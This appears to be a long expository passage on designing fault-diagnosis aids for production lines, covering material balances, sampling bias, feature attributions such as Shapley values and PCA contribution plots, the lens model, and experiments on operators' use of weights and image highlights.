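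The item most likely to expose the rising level was the material balance, which compares how much liquid enters with how much leaves. The tower held 154,800 gallons when full, or about 910 gallons per foot. Liquid was flowing in at 20,000 barrels a day, which is 35,000 gallons an hour and enough to raise the level by 38 feet an hour. The tower had contained 13 feet of liquid at the end of the night shift's filling. By 11:16, after 1.42 hours with nothing leaving, the level should have been

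13 + 38 × 1.42 ≈ 67 feet,

which matches the Board's own figure. The flow meter at the outlet was also faulty and wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. Even with that error, the calculation gives more than 50 feet at a time when the level display showed less than nine. The tower did not overflow until two hours later.

The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP change this. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had made a similar recommendation after a 1994 explosion at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, where liquid also flowed into a tower for hours while the outlet was shut.

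A balance on the screen might still not have prevented the explosion. The operator knew that the outlet valve was closed. He believed that the night shift had filled only the tower, so for a while he could have assumed that the missing liquid was filling pipes and heat exchangers. He was running three units at once with little help, and the Board also identified fatigue and a poor shift handover as problems. But unlike the list of inputs, the balance would have shown him a clear conflict to investigate.

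Packaging lines allow similar checks. Müller and colleagues suggest that software compare the speed of the moulding unit with that of the packaging machines. If 500 bars a minute enter a buffer and 460 leave it, 1,200 bars accumulate in half an hour. If the buffer's level reading has not changed in that time, either the level sensor or one of the counts is wrong.

### How the past data were collected

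An aid that learns from experience also depends on data from earlier production. Even if the live readings are all correct, the aid may be comparing them with records from another product or a biased selection of stops.

Bias can arise even in automatic quality control. In an example from Müller and colleagues, a plant inspects only every 100th casting mould. If the temperature in the moulding unit rises and falls in a cycle of 50 moulds, every inspected mould comes from the same point in the cycle. A defect that occurs only at the opposite point will never appear in the data, however long the plant collects them. Varying the interval would solve the problem.

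People introduce another bias when they look for a possible cause mainly after something has gone wrong. Müller and colleagues therefore want the aid to show how often hollow bottoms occur overall (20% of bars in their example), when the fault is present (25%) and when it is absent (18%).

The last two figures allow an estimate of how often an operator who finds hollow bottoms after a stop would be right to blame them. Out of 100 situations with the fault, 25 involve hollow bottoms and 75 do not. In situations without the fault, the ratio is 18 to 82. If hollow bottoms had no effect, the same ratio should hold among the faults, and the 75 would be accompanied by

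75 × 18/82 ≈ 16.5

situations in which hollow bottoms were present by coincidence. The actual number is 25, so the excess is about 8.5. Hollow bottoms would therefore explain only about a third of the faults in which operators find them, and less than a tenth of all the faults. Even this assumes that the fault is fairly rare and that nothing else produces the excess. A problem in the moulding unit, for instance, might cause both the hollow bottoms and the fault.

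**Unequal samples.** The number of past measurements also matters. Suppose that hollow bottoms appear in 78 of the aid's 311 measurements for milk chocolate and in 4 of its 17 for caramel, about a quarter in each case. The 95% confidence interval is 21% to 30% for milk chocolate, but 10% to 47% for caramel. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25% and 18% with the usual statistical test, the plant would need about 540 situations with the fault and as many without it. The caramel measurements are therefore too few to show whether hollow bottoms matter, and so are the milk chocolate measurements.

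A single accuracy figure for a trained model can obscure this imbalance. If the model is right in 90% of the milk chocolate cases and 50% of the caramel cases, its overall accuracy on these 328 measurements is 88%. That number would badly mislead an operator running caramel. The display should show the number of examples and the accuracy for the current product, and indicate when the training data contained no examples of it.

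A large sample can still be unrepresentative. The 311 measurements might all come from one week in winter, or from stops serious enough for someone to write down. The display should therefore show when and why the measurements were collected, as well as how many there are.

Collections of past cases have a similar weakness, because operators may be more likely to record a remedy that worked than one that failed. Suppose the aid shows that cleaning the belt ended the fault in 7 of 10 similar cases. If operators record 90% of their successes but only 30% of their failures, those 10 cases represent about 7.8 successes and 10 failures. The true success rate is about 44% rather than 70%.

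### Whether people correct for a biased sample

Telling operators how a sample came about helps only if they take it into account. Müller and colleagues, citing the psychologist Klaus Fiedler (2000), report that people are good at drawing conclusions from a sample but bad at judging whether it is representative. Operators who never see the fault-free situations may reason sensibly about the stops they remember and still reach the wrong conclusion.

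Experiments on financial advertising suggest that disclosing how data were selected can help. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) showed that investment companies advertise their better funds. The median performance rank of the advertised funds lay between the 79th and 100th percentile. In an experiment, financial professionals as well as novice investors treated the advertised results as typical unless the advertisement made the selection clear.

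In another experiment, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the error for a large, well-known company, although people's statistical reasoning ability also mattered. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection well enough but tend not to think about the cases outside the sample. This is encouraging for the design of decision aids, since a short reminder is easier to provide than a course in statistics.

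The result may not carry over fully to a production line, where operators may be standing beside a stopped machine. Readers of an advertisement can easily guess that a company wants its funds to look good, but operators may find it harder to tell which way a sample is biased. They can infer from the note "Mostly checked after faults" that hollow bottoms look more important than they are, but they can't infer the direction of the bias from "Only every 100th mould inspected".

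An operator who knows the direction of the error may still not know its size. Reading that most checks followed a fault, for example, is not enough to deduce that hollow bottoms occur in 18% of fault-free situations. If plant staff know how the data were selected, the software should correct for the selection before displaying a result. If the comparison figure is missing, the aid could prompt operators to inspect a few bars at random times while the line is running well. These inspections take some of their time, but on-screen wording cannot replace them.

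## Showing how much each input counted

An operator may know that every reading on the screen is correct but not which ones led to the suggestion. A display can show this with a number or bar beside each reading, giving either its weight in the model or its contribution, the amount by which it moved the result in this case. Both differ from the reading's predictive value, which does not depend on the model.

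In a linear model, a reading x contributes

w(x − m)

to the score, where w is its weight and m is its mean in normal production. Suppose that an aid scores the evidence for a soiled conveyor belt from three readings on the chocolate line:

| Reading | Weight | Distance above mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.5 per °C | 4 °C | 2.0 |
| Time in buffer | 0.1 per minute | 10 minutes | 1.0 |
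| Motor current | 2 per ampere | 0.25 amperes | 0.5 |

Motor current has the largest weight but makes the smallest contribution. An operator who saw only the weights might look at the motor first, although temperature accounts for 2.0 of the 3.5 points. Weights also change with the unit of measurement. If the sensor reported milliamperes, the motor current's weight would be 0.002 and look negligible, but its contribution would still be 0.5.

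An input's contribution depends on the average it is compared with. If the current product normally runs 3 °C warmer than the average for all products, a temperature 4 °C above that average is only 1 °C above what is usual for this product. Compared with the product's own average, temperature contributes 0.5, and time in the buffer becomes the main reason for the suggestion. The display should therefore name the comparison, for example "4 °C above the average for all products".

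Operators can't tell from the weight or the contribution whether temperature deserves to count that much. If the right weight for dark chocolate is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the correct contribution is 0.4, but the display will still show 2.0. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people focus on how extreme a piece of evidence is and neglect how valid it is, so operators may overrate a large temperature deviation even without a contribution bar. The bar corrects this tendency if the weight is right but reinforces it if the weight is too high.

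Some displays show how important a reading is across all past cases rather than in the current one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) compares two rankings of inputs on 1,000 simulated machine records. One ranks the inputs by their importance over the whole data set. The other comes from LIME, which slightly varies the inputs of a single case and fits a simple linear model to the results. The rankings differed notably. The single-case ranking is the relevant one for the fault an operator is diagnosing.

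### Shapley values for models that are not simple sums

In many models, the effect of one reading depends on the others, so no single weight describes it. Suppose a neural network estimates a 10% probability that the belt is soiled when the network has neither the chocolate's temperature nor its time in the buffer. The estimate is 20% with the temperature alone, 15% with the buffer time alone, and 60% with both, because warm chocolate soils the belt mainly after a long wait. Adding the temperature therefore raises the estimate by 10 percentage points if the network doesn't yet have the buffer time, and by 45 if it does.

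The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, averages over the possible orders. Temperature gets (10 + 45)/2 = 27.5 points and buffer time gets (5 + 40)/2 = 22.5. Together they make up the full 50-point rise. For N readings, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of readings that excludes reading i, |S| is the number of readings in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those readings. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the readings in S come before reading i.

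The number of sets doubles with each additional reading. Ten readings have 1,024 sets and 51 have more than two quadrillion, so software normally estimates the values. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for doing this, but even SHAP can be too slow for live monitoring. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a shortcut whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. It also groups neighbouring inputs, which saves more time but makes the explanation coarser.

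If a model simply adds up a separate term for each reading, there is no need to compute Shapley values. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) proves that the reading's own term then leads to the same decisions as its Shapley value.

The formula does not define the model's output "without" a reading. Software usually substitutes values from past production. If it chooses them without regard to the other readings, it can create combinations that never occur, such as a machine at full speed with the motor current of an idle one. The model's output for such a combination may mean very little. Takeishi (2019) points out in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* that readings usually do depend on one another where anomaly detection based on PCA reconstruction errors works.

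### Why a large contribution need not point to the cause

An attribution method, such as SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs. It describes how the output would change with different inputs, not how the machine would behave if somebody cooled the chocolate. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents its ranking of sensors as a property of the model, with no guarantee that it identifies physical causes. Maged and colleagues give the example of an overheating machine tool, where the explanation highlights the temperature but the cause may be a broken thermostat, a problem with the coolant or a clogged nozzle.

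In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to identify faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. They applied SHAP and integrated gradients to the network. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each input as the inputs move from baseline values to their actual ones.

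In one fault, the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system fluctuates. The network recognised this fault with 99% accuracy, and both methods ranked the reactor temperature and the cooling water valve highest. But the valve was only compensating for the change in the incoming water's temperature. That temperature was not among the network's 53 inputs, so no attribution method could have highlighted it.

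The same few variables stood out for other faults that directly affect the reactor, including a sticking cooling water valve. An operator who sees the valve highlighted therefore cannot tell whether to repair it or leave it alone. The name of the fault would tell them, but the network learned its fault names from labelled examples and has none for a new fault.

For a fault in the feed composition, SHAP ranked compressor work and a separator temperature highest, while integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling water temperature and valve highest. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because the variables it ranked highest had moved further from normal. That is a good reason for an operator to look at those variables, but it doesn't show that the network relied on them.

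Attributions can still narrow the search. When one raw material failed to arrive, both methods highlighted the valve that controls its supply, and Gravanis and colleagues think such methods are mainly useful for finding the affected part of the plant. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) tries to go further on the same simulated plant by using SHAP to select variables and then estimating a diagram of which ones affect which others. Such a diagram can also be wrong if an unmeasured factor affects several readings.

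### How a fault in one sensor spreads to intact ones

Statistical process monitoring uses contribution plots to show how much each sensor counted toward an alarm. The software commonly relies on principal component analysis, which finds patterns in how readings rise and fall together during normal production. It keeps the strongest patterns and uses them to reconstruct each new set of readings. The difference between a reading and its reconstruction is the residual. If the sum of the squared residuals exceeds a limit, the software raises an alarm, and the contribution plot shows each sensor's squared residual as a bar.

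The sensor with the tallest bar may not be the faulty one, even in a very simple case, although operators will naturally suspect it. Suppose three sensors share one pattern, with loadings (how strongly each sensor takes part in the pattern) of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.316. Their readings are all scaled to a mean of zero. The process is normal, but sensor 1 reads one unit too high, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0.

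To find how strongly the pattern is present, the software multiplies each reading by its loading and adds up the results, which gives 0.9. It then multiplies each loading by 0.9 to reconstruct the readings as 0.81, 0.27 and 0.284. The residuals are 0.19, −0.27 and −0.284, and their squares are about 0.036, 0.073 and 0.081. The faulty sensor accounts for only 19% of the sum of the squares and has the shortest bar.

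This happens because the false reading pulls the reconstruction towards itself. Its own residual shrinks, while the reconstructed values for the intact sensors move away from their correct readings. Engineers call this smearing. A larger fault would not make the plot clearer, because all three residuals would grow by the same factor.

*Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2009) proposes a remedy. For each sensor in turn, the software finds the replacement value that would reduce the sum of squared residuals the most. This reduction is the sensor's reconstruction-based contribution. It equals the sensor's squared residual divided by a constant for that sensor. With a single pattern, the constant is 1 minus the squared loading, which gives 0.19, 0.91 and 0.90 in the example.

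| Sensor | Squared residual | Share | Reconstruction-based contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 0.036 | 19% | 0.190 | 53% |
| 2 (intact) | 0.073 | 38% | 0.080 | 22% |
| 3 (intact) | 0.081 | 43% | 0.090 | 25% |

Replacing sensor 1's reading would remove the whole deviation of 0.190, so the faulty sensor now ranks first. But the intact sensors still receive almost half the total, so an operator who checks every sensor with a visible bar will waste time on them.

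In a 2008 conference paper, Alcala and Qin prove that the new method always ranks the faulty sensor at least as high as the others if its error is the only deviation. Ordinary contribution plots don't guarantee this, however large the error. To test smaller errors among normal fluctuations, they simulated 2,000 faults in a process with six sensors. When the sum of squared residuals had detected a fault, the ordinary plot of those residuals identified the right sensor in 78.3% of cases and the new method in 90.9%. The choice of index mattered at least as much as the choice of method. When they diagnosed the same faults with an index that also takes into account how far the readings have moved along the normal patterns, the ordinary plot was right in 95.3% of cases and the new method in 97.9%.

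The guarantee covers a single faulty sensor, but a soiled belt is a fault in the process and may change several correct readings at once. Alcala and Qin note that their method can also test for a combination of changes, but this requires knowing which changes a soiled belt produces. *ABIGX* (2023) criticises most extensions of the method to non-linear models for neglecting the connections between variables.

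Software can also reduce smearing by waiting before it declares a sensor faulty. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, monitored 18 sensors on a light aircraft ten times a second. A sensor's score rose by 0.01 each time it ranked first and fell by 0.005 each time it did not. The software declared a sensor faulty only when its score reached 0.2, which takes at least two seconds. The filter was particularly effective at reducing false alarms. On a packaging line, a two-second delay would do little harm and could spare the operator a display whose tallest bar keeps changing.

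### Newer tests on industrial data

Shapley values can also reduce smearing. Takeishi altered one feature at a time in data on 87 cars, for a total of 957 trials. In one trial he changed a car's weight, but the largest residual was for its engine size. Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than the raw residuals did.

However, Blum and colleagues found a serious weakness in tests based on Shapley values. They simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added an error to only one. As the error grew, the probability that such a test would also declare the intact sensor faulty approached 1. A test of the intact sensor alone did not have this problem. Fang (2026) has since proved in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* that for some correlated sensors the two tests are fundamentally different and have different error rates.

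The distance T², which measures how unusual a combination of readings is, shows how this happens. Suppose machine speed is exactly average and a faulty sensor puts motor current four standard deviations too high. Speed alone gives a distance of 0, current alone gives 16, and both together give 16/0.36 ≈ 44.4. The Shapley value for speed is half of 0 plus half of (44.4 − 16), or 14.2. For current it is half of 16 plus half of 44.4, or 30.2. Speed receives nearly a third of the total because an average speed would be unusual if the motor current really were that high.

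The faulty sensor still ranks first in this example, so a display that lists sensors in order would direct the operator to the right one. But a display that coloured every sensor with a value above 9 (three standard deviations, squared) would mark both. Doubling the error would quadruple both values, so a large enough error would push the intact sensor past any fixed limit.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. They used records from a small but realistic water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, where researchers had staged 41 attacks. For each anomaly, they measured what share of the components responsible ranked in the top three or top ten.

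| Method | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| A common version of SHAP | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| ShaTS, a Shapley method for time series | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Conditional attribution | 53.7% | 69.4% |

The common version of SHAP did no better than chance, since a random ranking of 51 components would score about 6% for the top three and 20% for the top ten. The detector that raised the alarms worked well. It found 90% of the anomalies, and 95% of its alarms were correct. An aid can therefore detect problems reliably but be almost useless for locating them.

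Conditional attribution, the new method, replaces a sensor's readings with those from the most similar normal situations on record, which avoids impossible combinations of readings. It still left almost half of the responsible components out of its top three. Mishra and colleagues also applied it to a working blast furnace with over 100 sensors, where the results agreed with experts' notes on past anomalies. Neither test measured whether operators diagnosed faults better with the rankings. A real fault may also have a cause that no sensor measures, whereas in a staged attack the right answer is the component that somebody manipulated.

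### What makes weights appropriate

To judge whether a model's weights are appropriate, one has to compare them with how the readings relate to the truth. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes this comparison. Researchers developed it to study human judgement, but it applies equally to software. It describes both the judgement and the truth as weighted sums of the same cues. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the resulting equation as

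r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

All the terms are correlations. In the table, the truth is how soiled the belt really is.

| Term | Definition | On the chocolate line |
|---|---|---|
| r, achievement | Correlation between judgements and truth | How closely the aid's score follows the state of the belt |
| Rₑ, predictability | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | How much the available readings can reveal about the belt |
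| Rₛ, consistency | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements | Whether the same readings always lead to the same score |
| G, matching | Correlation between the two weighted sums | Whether the aid uses the readings as it should |
| C, unmodelled agreement | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | Knowledge from outside these cues, or from combinations that a sum misses |

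The weights suit the present situation if G is close to 1. Completeness mainly affects Rₑ, because a missing sensor limits what even the best weights can achieve. A linear aid always gives the same score for the same readings, so its Rₛ is 1, the second half of the equation is zero, and its achievement is G times Rₑ. If Rₑ is 0.8, an aid with perfect weights achieves 0.8 and an aid with a G of 0.6 achieves 0.48.

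An operator may be less consistent but know more. With an Rₛ of 0.75, a G of 0.9 and a C of 0.4, the operator's achievement is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.66 ≈ 0.70.

The operator does worse than the aid with perfect weights but much better than one with poor weights. About 0.16 of the 0.70 comes from C, such as having seen chocolate on the belt.

Low achievement does not prove that the weights are wrong. In an example from the Brunswik Society (2025), ten clinical psychologists judged the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. Their judgments had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' test scores. The psychologists may have used the features badly, or the features may reveal little about IQ. Wrong weights are common, though. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) in which people's weights systematically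 differed from the cues' real predictive value.

Software can even count an input in the wrong direction. *Represented but misread* studied language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a short chat message. After the final stages of training, several models treated long words as a sign of AI, although the human messages contained more of them.

A weight that looks wrong may also be harmless. Suppose two readings deserve equal weight, but an aid ignores one of them. If the readings have a correlation of 0.8, G is still 0.95, because the reading the aid uses carries most of the same information. If the correlation falls to zero, G drops to 0.71. An operator cannot tell from the zero weight which situation applies. A warning that two readings have stopped moving together as they normally do would be more useful.

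### What people do with this information

Researchers have used the lens model to give people feedback about their own judgement or about an aid. Seong and Bisantz, in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), had participants identify aircraft with aids of varying quality. Participants who also received lens model information about the aid performed significantly better than those who didn't, and they could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely.

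This is the most encouraging result for showing how an aid uses its cues, but the experiment was not about machine faults. *On the effectiveness of cognitive feedback from an interface agent* (1997) studied ten experts solving diagnostic problems with complex industrial machinery, supported by a system that retrieved past cases. Task information, which describes how cues relate to the right answer, had no effect on their performance or mental effort. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The experts may also have already known these relations. In an earlier judgement experiment, *Effects of cognitive feedback components* (1994), task information was the part of the feedback people needed to improve, while the display format made little difference.

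In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four much larger experiments to test what happens when people can see a model's weights. They asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

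In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one but, on average, less accurate than the model alone.

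The test also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so their price was far too high. People who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who did not, even though visible weights should have made the mistake easier to spot. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result.

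In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, some screens carried a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates and removed the disadvantage of visible weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

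Unlike laypeople pricing apartments online, machine operators know their line. The mistakes they can best correct involve facts the model does not have, whereas the number of bathrooms in the apartment task was on the screen. Displayed weights could still be more distracting on a packaging line, where a stop may last less than two minutes. A warning about unusual inputs would be easy to adopt there, because T² already detects unusual combinations of readings. The weights could stay hidden until the operator asks for them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest.

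In a pilot study for the third experiment, people who had seen the simple model's weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to its predictions, even before seeing those predictions. They had apparently learned the weights and started using them. This could help train a seasonal worker, but it also means that the worker's opinion is no longer an independent check on the aid.

### Letting operators change the weights

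Müller and colleagues want operators to be able to change weights and exclude cues. The best-known evidence on adjustable algorithms concerns acceptance. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Participants changed the final forecast, not the weights behind it. Changing a weight has a wider effect than overriding one suggestion because it affects every later diagnosis until somebody changes it back.

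If operators are more willing to use an aid they can adjust, results can improve even if the adjustments don't make the aid more accurate. Suppose an operator is right about 60% of faults alone and the aid is right about 75%. If the operator uses a fixed aid for 40% of faults, overall accuracy is 66%. If the operator finds an adjustable aid more appealing and uses it for 80% of faults, overall accuracy rises to almost 70%, even if the adjustments lower the aid's accuracy from 75% to 72%.

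The effect reverses when the aid is poor. If a missing sensor reduces the aid's accuracy to 40%, an operator who uses the fixed aid for 40% of faults is right 52% of the time. An operator with the adjustable aid is right only 48% of the time, even if the adjustments raise the aid's accuracy to 45%. Operators who feel in control may thus rely more on an aid when they should rely on it less.

Changing the weights improves the diagnosis itself only if it raises G. Suppose the aid gives temperature, buffer time and motor current weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the right weights for today's product are 1, 2 and 2. If the readings are independent and on the same scale, G is 0.80. If an operator correctly lowers the weight of temperature to 1, G rises to 0.95, but if the operator wrongly excludes buffer time instead, G falls to 0.53. If these were the only two changes, operators would have to choose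 the right one about 65% of the time to keep the average G at 0.80.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. According to Müller and colleagues, people seldom weigh all cues by importance and prefer simpler rules, so setting numerical weights is unfamiliar to them. People also look for information that supports what they already believe. An operator who suspects the belt could move the sliders until the belt comes first and then take the result as confirmation.

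Excluding a reading because its sensor has failed is much safer than setting weights freely, since a colleague can check the reason. It is similarly safe to select a product, such as "dark chocolate", so that the software loads weights learned from that product. In both cases, operators use specific facts they know and don't have to guess how much a reading should count. If they can also set weights freely, the screen should keep the original ranking visible beside the adjusted one, and the software should restore the original weights when the product changes.

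A plant could test fairly cheaply whether the changes help by having the software record the original and adjusted rankings at every stop and compare them with the cause that the operator or a technician eventually confirms. If the adjusted ranking is right more often, operators are adding knowledge that the aid lacks. If it is right no more often but operators use the aid more, adjustable weights have only made the aid more acceptable to them. The confirmation would have to come from an inspection or a successful repair, because an operator who has just moved the belt to the top of the list may also be inclined to record the belt as the cause.

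## Image highlights and written explanations

A photograph of a chocolate mould may contain a million pixels, too many for an operator to review each one's contribution to the output. Aids that inspect images therefore colour or outline the areas that affected their output most. Other aids explain a suggestion in a few sentences, often written by a language model.

A diagnosis and its explanation can be right or wrong independently. Suppose a conveyor belt is soiled. A decision aid may correctly suggest a soiled belt but cite a high motor current when the current is normal. Or it may wrongly suggest lost vacuum and accurately report that it relied on a low suction reading, which came from a broken sensor. An operator who judges the suggestion only by its explanation might reject the correct diagnosis and accept the wrong one.

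### How software computes a highlight

A neural network that classifies images gives each class a score. The simplest way to find which areas of an image affected the score for "faulty" is to cover each area and see how much the score changes. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, called occlusion, along with several faster ones. For example, if the score falls from 0.90 to 0.25 when a grey square covers one bar but hardly changes when the square covers any other, the software highlights that bar.

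Occlusion is slow because the network has to classify the image again for every position of the square. Gradient methods need only one pass back through the network to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, the most common method, applies this idea to a late layer of the network. The layer consists of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The highlight for a grid cell is

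L = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the strength of pattern k in that cell and αₖ is the pattern's average effect on the score. Suppose there are two patterns, a dark line with an α of 2 and a glossy surface with an α of −1. A cell with strengths of 0.8 and 0.1 gets a value of 1.5 and appears in a bright colour. A cell with strengths of 0.3 and 0.9 would get −0.3, which the method sets to zero.

The operator therefore doesn't see which areas counted against a fault. The bright cell also doesn't show what pattern made it bright, which could be a crack, a hair or a shadow. Müller (2024) writes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that these maps show where the AI is attending but not what it does with the information.

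Resolution is also limited, because the grid often has only 7 by 7 cells. On a picture of a mould with three rows of 27 bars, each cell would be almost four bars wide, so the highlight could not single out one bar. Some faults also have no single location, such as when every bar in a row sits slightly too far to the left.

Highlights also depend on the method used to produce them. For one X-ray classifier, Grad-CAM maps had an average correlation of 0.92 with the maps from a second method but only 0.63 with those from a third. If a highlight marks an intact bar, the operator cannot tell from the picture whether the network responded to something irrelevant or the highlighting method misrepresented a network that responded to the real fault.

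### When the highlight marks the wrong bar

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested how misplaced highlights affect inspection. They ran two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool. The participants had five seconds to decide whether a picture of a mould with 81 chocolate bars showed a faulty bar.

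Before each picture, they saw a message showing whether the aid had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of the trials with the aid, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers simulated the aid, choosing the verdicts and placing the boxes themselves, to control every kind of error.

Two thirds of the moulds were faulty. The aid's support was fully correct in 70% of trials. In another 10%, the verdict "faulty" was right, but the box marked an intact bar away from the real fault. The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest faults to see, and had these results:

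| Situation | Share of trials | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detected, box on the fault | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault detected, box on an intact bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed by the aid, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Intact mould, verdict "okay", no box | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Intact mould, false alarm, box on an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

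Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Correct boxes almost eliminated errors, but misplaced boxes led people to overlook more than half of the faults.

Eye tracking helps explain the harm. When the box was misplaced, people looked at the real fault in only 53.6% of trials, compared with 74.9% when they had no boxes, and they searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. Many apparently checked the marked bar, found it intact and concluded that the verdict was wrong too. They would have done better to accept the verdict without checking, because it was right in all of these trials. People made about as many errors with a misplaced box as when the aid missed the fault, so the misplaced box cancelled the benefit of a correct verdict.

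Pooled over all trials, however, errors still fell from 24.3% to 12.5%. Correct boxes were almost five times as common as misplaced ones, and they also had a slightly larger effect. They lowered the overall error rate by about

0.467 × 30.8 ≈ 14.4 percentage points,

while misplaced boxes raised it by only 0.10 × 24.8 ≈ 2.5 points. The benefit therefore depends on how often each situation occurs. When the researchers gave all five situations equal weight, the average error rate was 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them.

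If the error rates in the first two rows stayed the same, boxes would do more harm than good on detected faults once about 55% of the boxes were misplaced. In the experiment, 18% were misplaced. But the error rates would probably change, because people who often saw misplaced boxes might learn to keep searching.

The boxes also changed which faults people missed. People overlooked about 34% of the faulty moulds without boxes and 17% with them. But the aid had missed, or marked in the wrong place, over nine tenths of the faults that people still overlooked with boxes, so a second inspector with the same aid would probably overlook many of the same faults.

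The first experiment included easier faults, such as air bubbles and pieces of nut, and both effects were smaller. Correct boxes cut errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, while misplaced boxes raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%. The pooled error rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. Highlights therefore seem to help and mislead people most when they struggle to find the fault themselves.

Stopping the search after finding the marked bar intact gives the right answer when the box is a false alarm, and in those cases boxes saved people a full second. In the experiment, a box on an intact bar was equally likely to mean a false alarm or a fault elsewhere. If only 2% of moulds were faulty and the aid made each kind of error at the same rate as in the experiment, such a box would mean a fault elsewhere about 1% of the time. Inspectors could then reasonably stop searching, unless a single missed fault would be very costly.

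### Factory workers inspecting circuit boards

Senoner and colleagues found a large benefit from heatmaps among experienced workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Forty-eight workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing or wrongly mounted components. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, and 26 also saw a heatmap that coloured suspicious areas.

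Workers with heatmaps achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for those without. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of faultless boards a worker approves and the percentage of defective boards the worker rejects, so a worker who approves every board scores only 50%. Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for the others, and took no longer.

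Unlike a classifier with Grad-CAM, this aid compared each picture with pictures of faultless boards, calculated the score from the similarity and coloured the areas that differed most. Such a map has a simpler meaning, since it shows where the board looks unusual. A worker can check this by comparing the marked area with the reference picture.

On its own, the aid had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers without heatmaps did much worse than if they had simply followed its score, while those with heatmaps did slightly better. Heatmaps helped mainly by keeping workers from overruling correct scores. They also helped workers catch wrong scores, which those with heatmaps corrected in 126 of 130 cases, compared with 95 of 110 for those without. This is encouraging, but the aid misjudged only five boards, so all these cases involve the same five pictures.

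| | Chocolate, second experiment | Circuit boards |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 people from a university pool | 48 factory workers |
| Available time | At most 5 seconds per picture | About 10 seconds per picture on average |
| Faulty products | 67% | 14% |
| Wrong verdicts | 20% | 2.5% |
| Right verdict, wrong place marked | 10% of trials, by design | No figure given |
| Help with checking | None | Picture of a faultless board |

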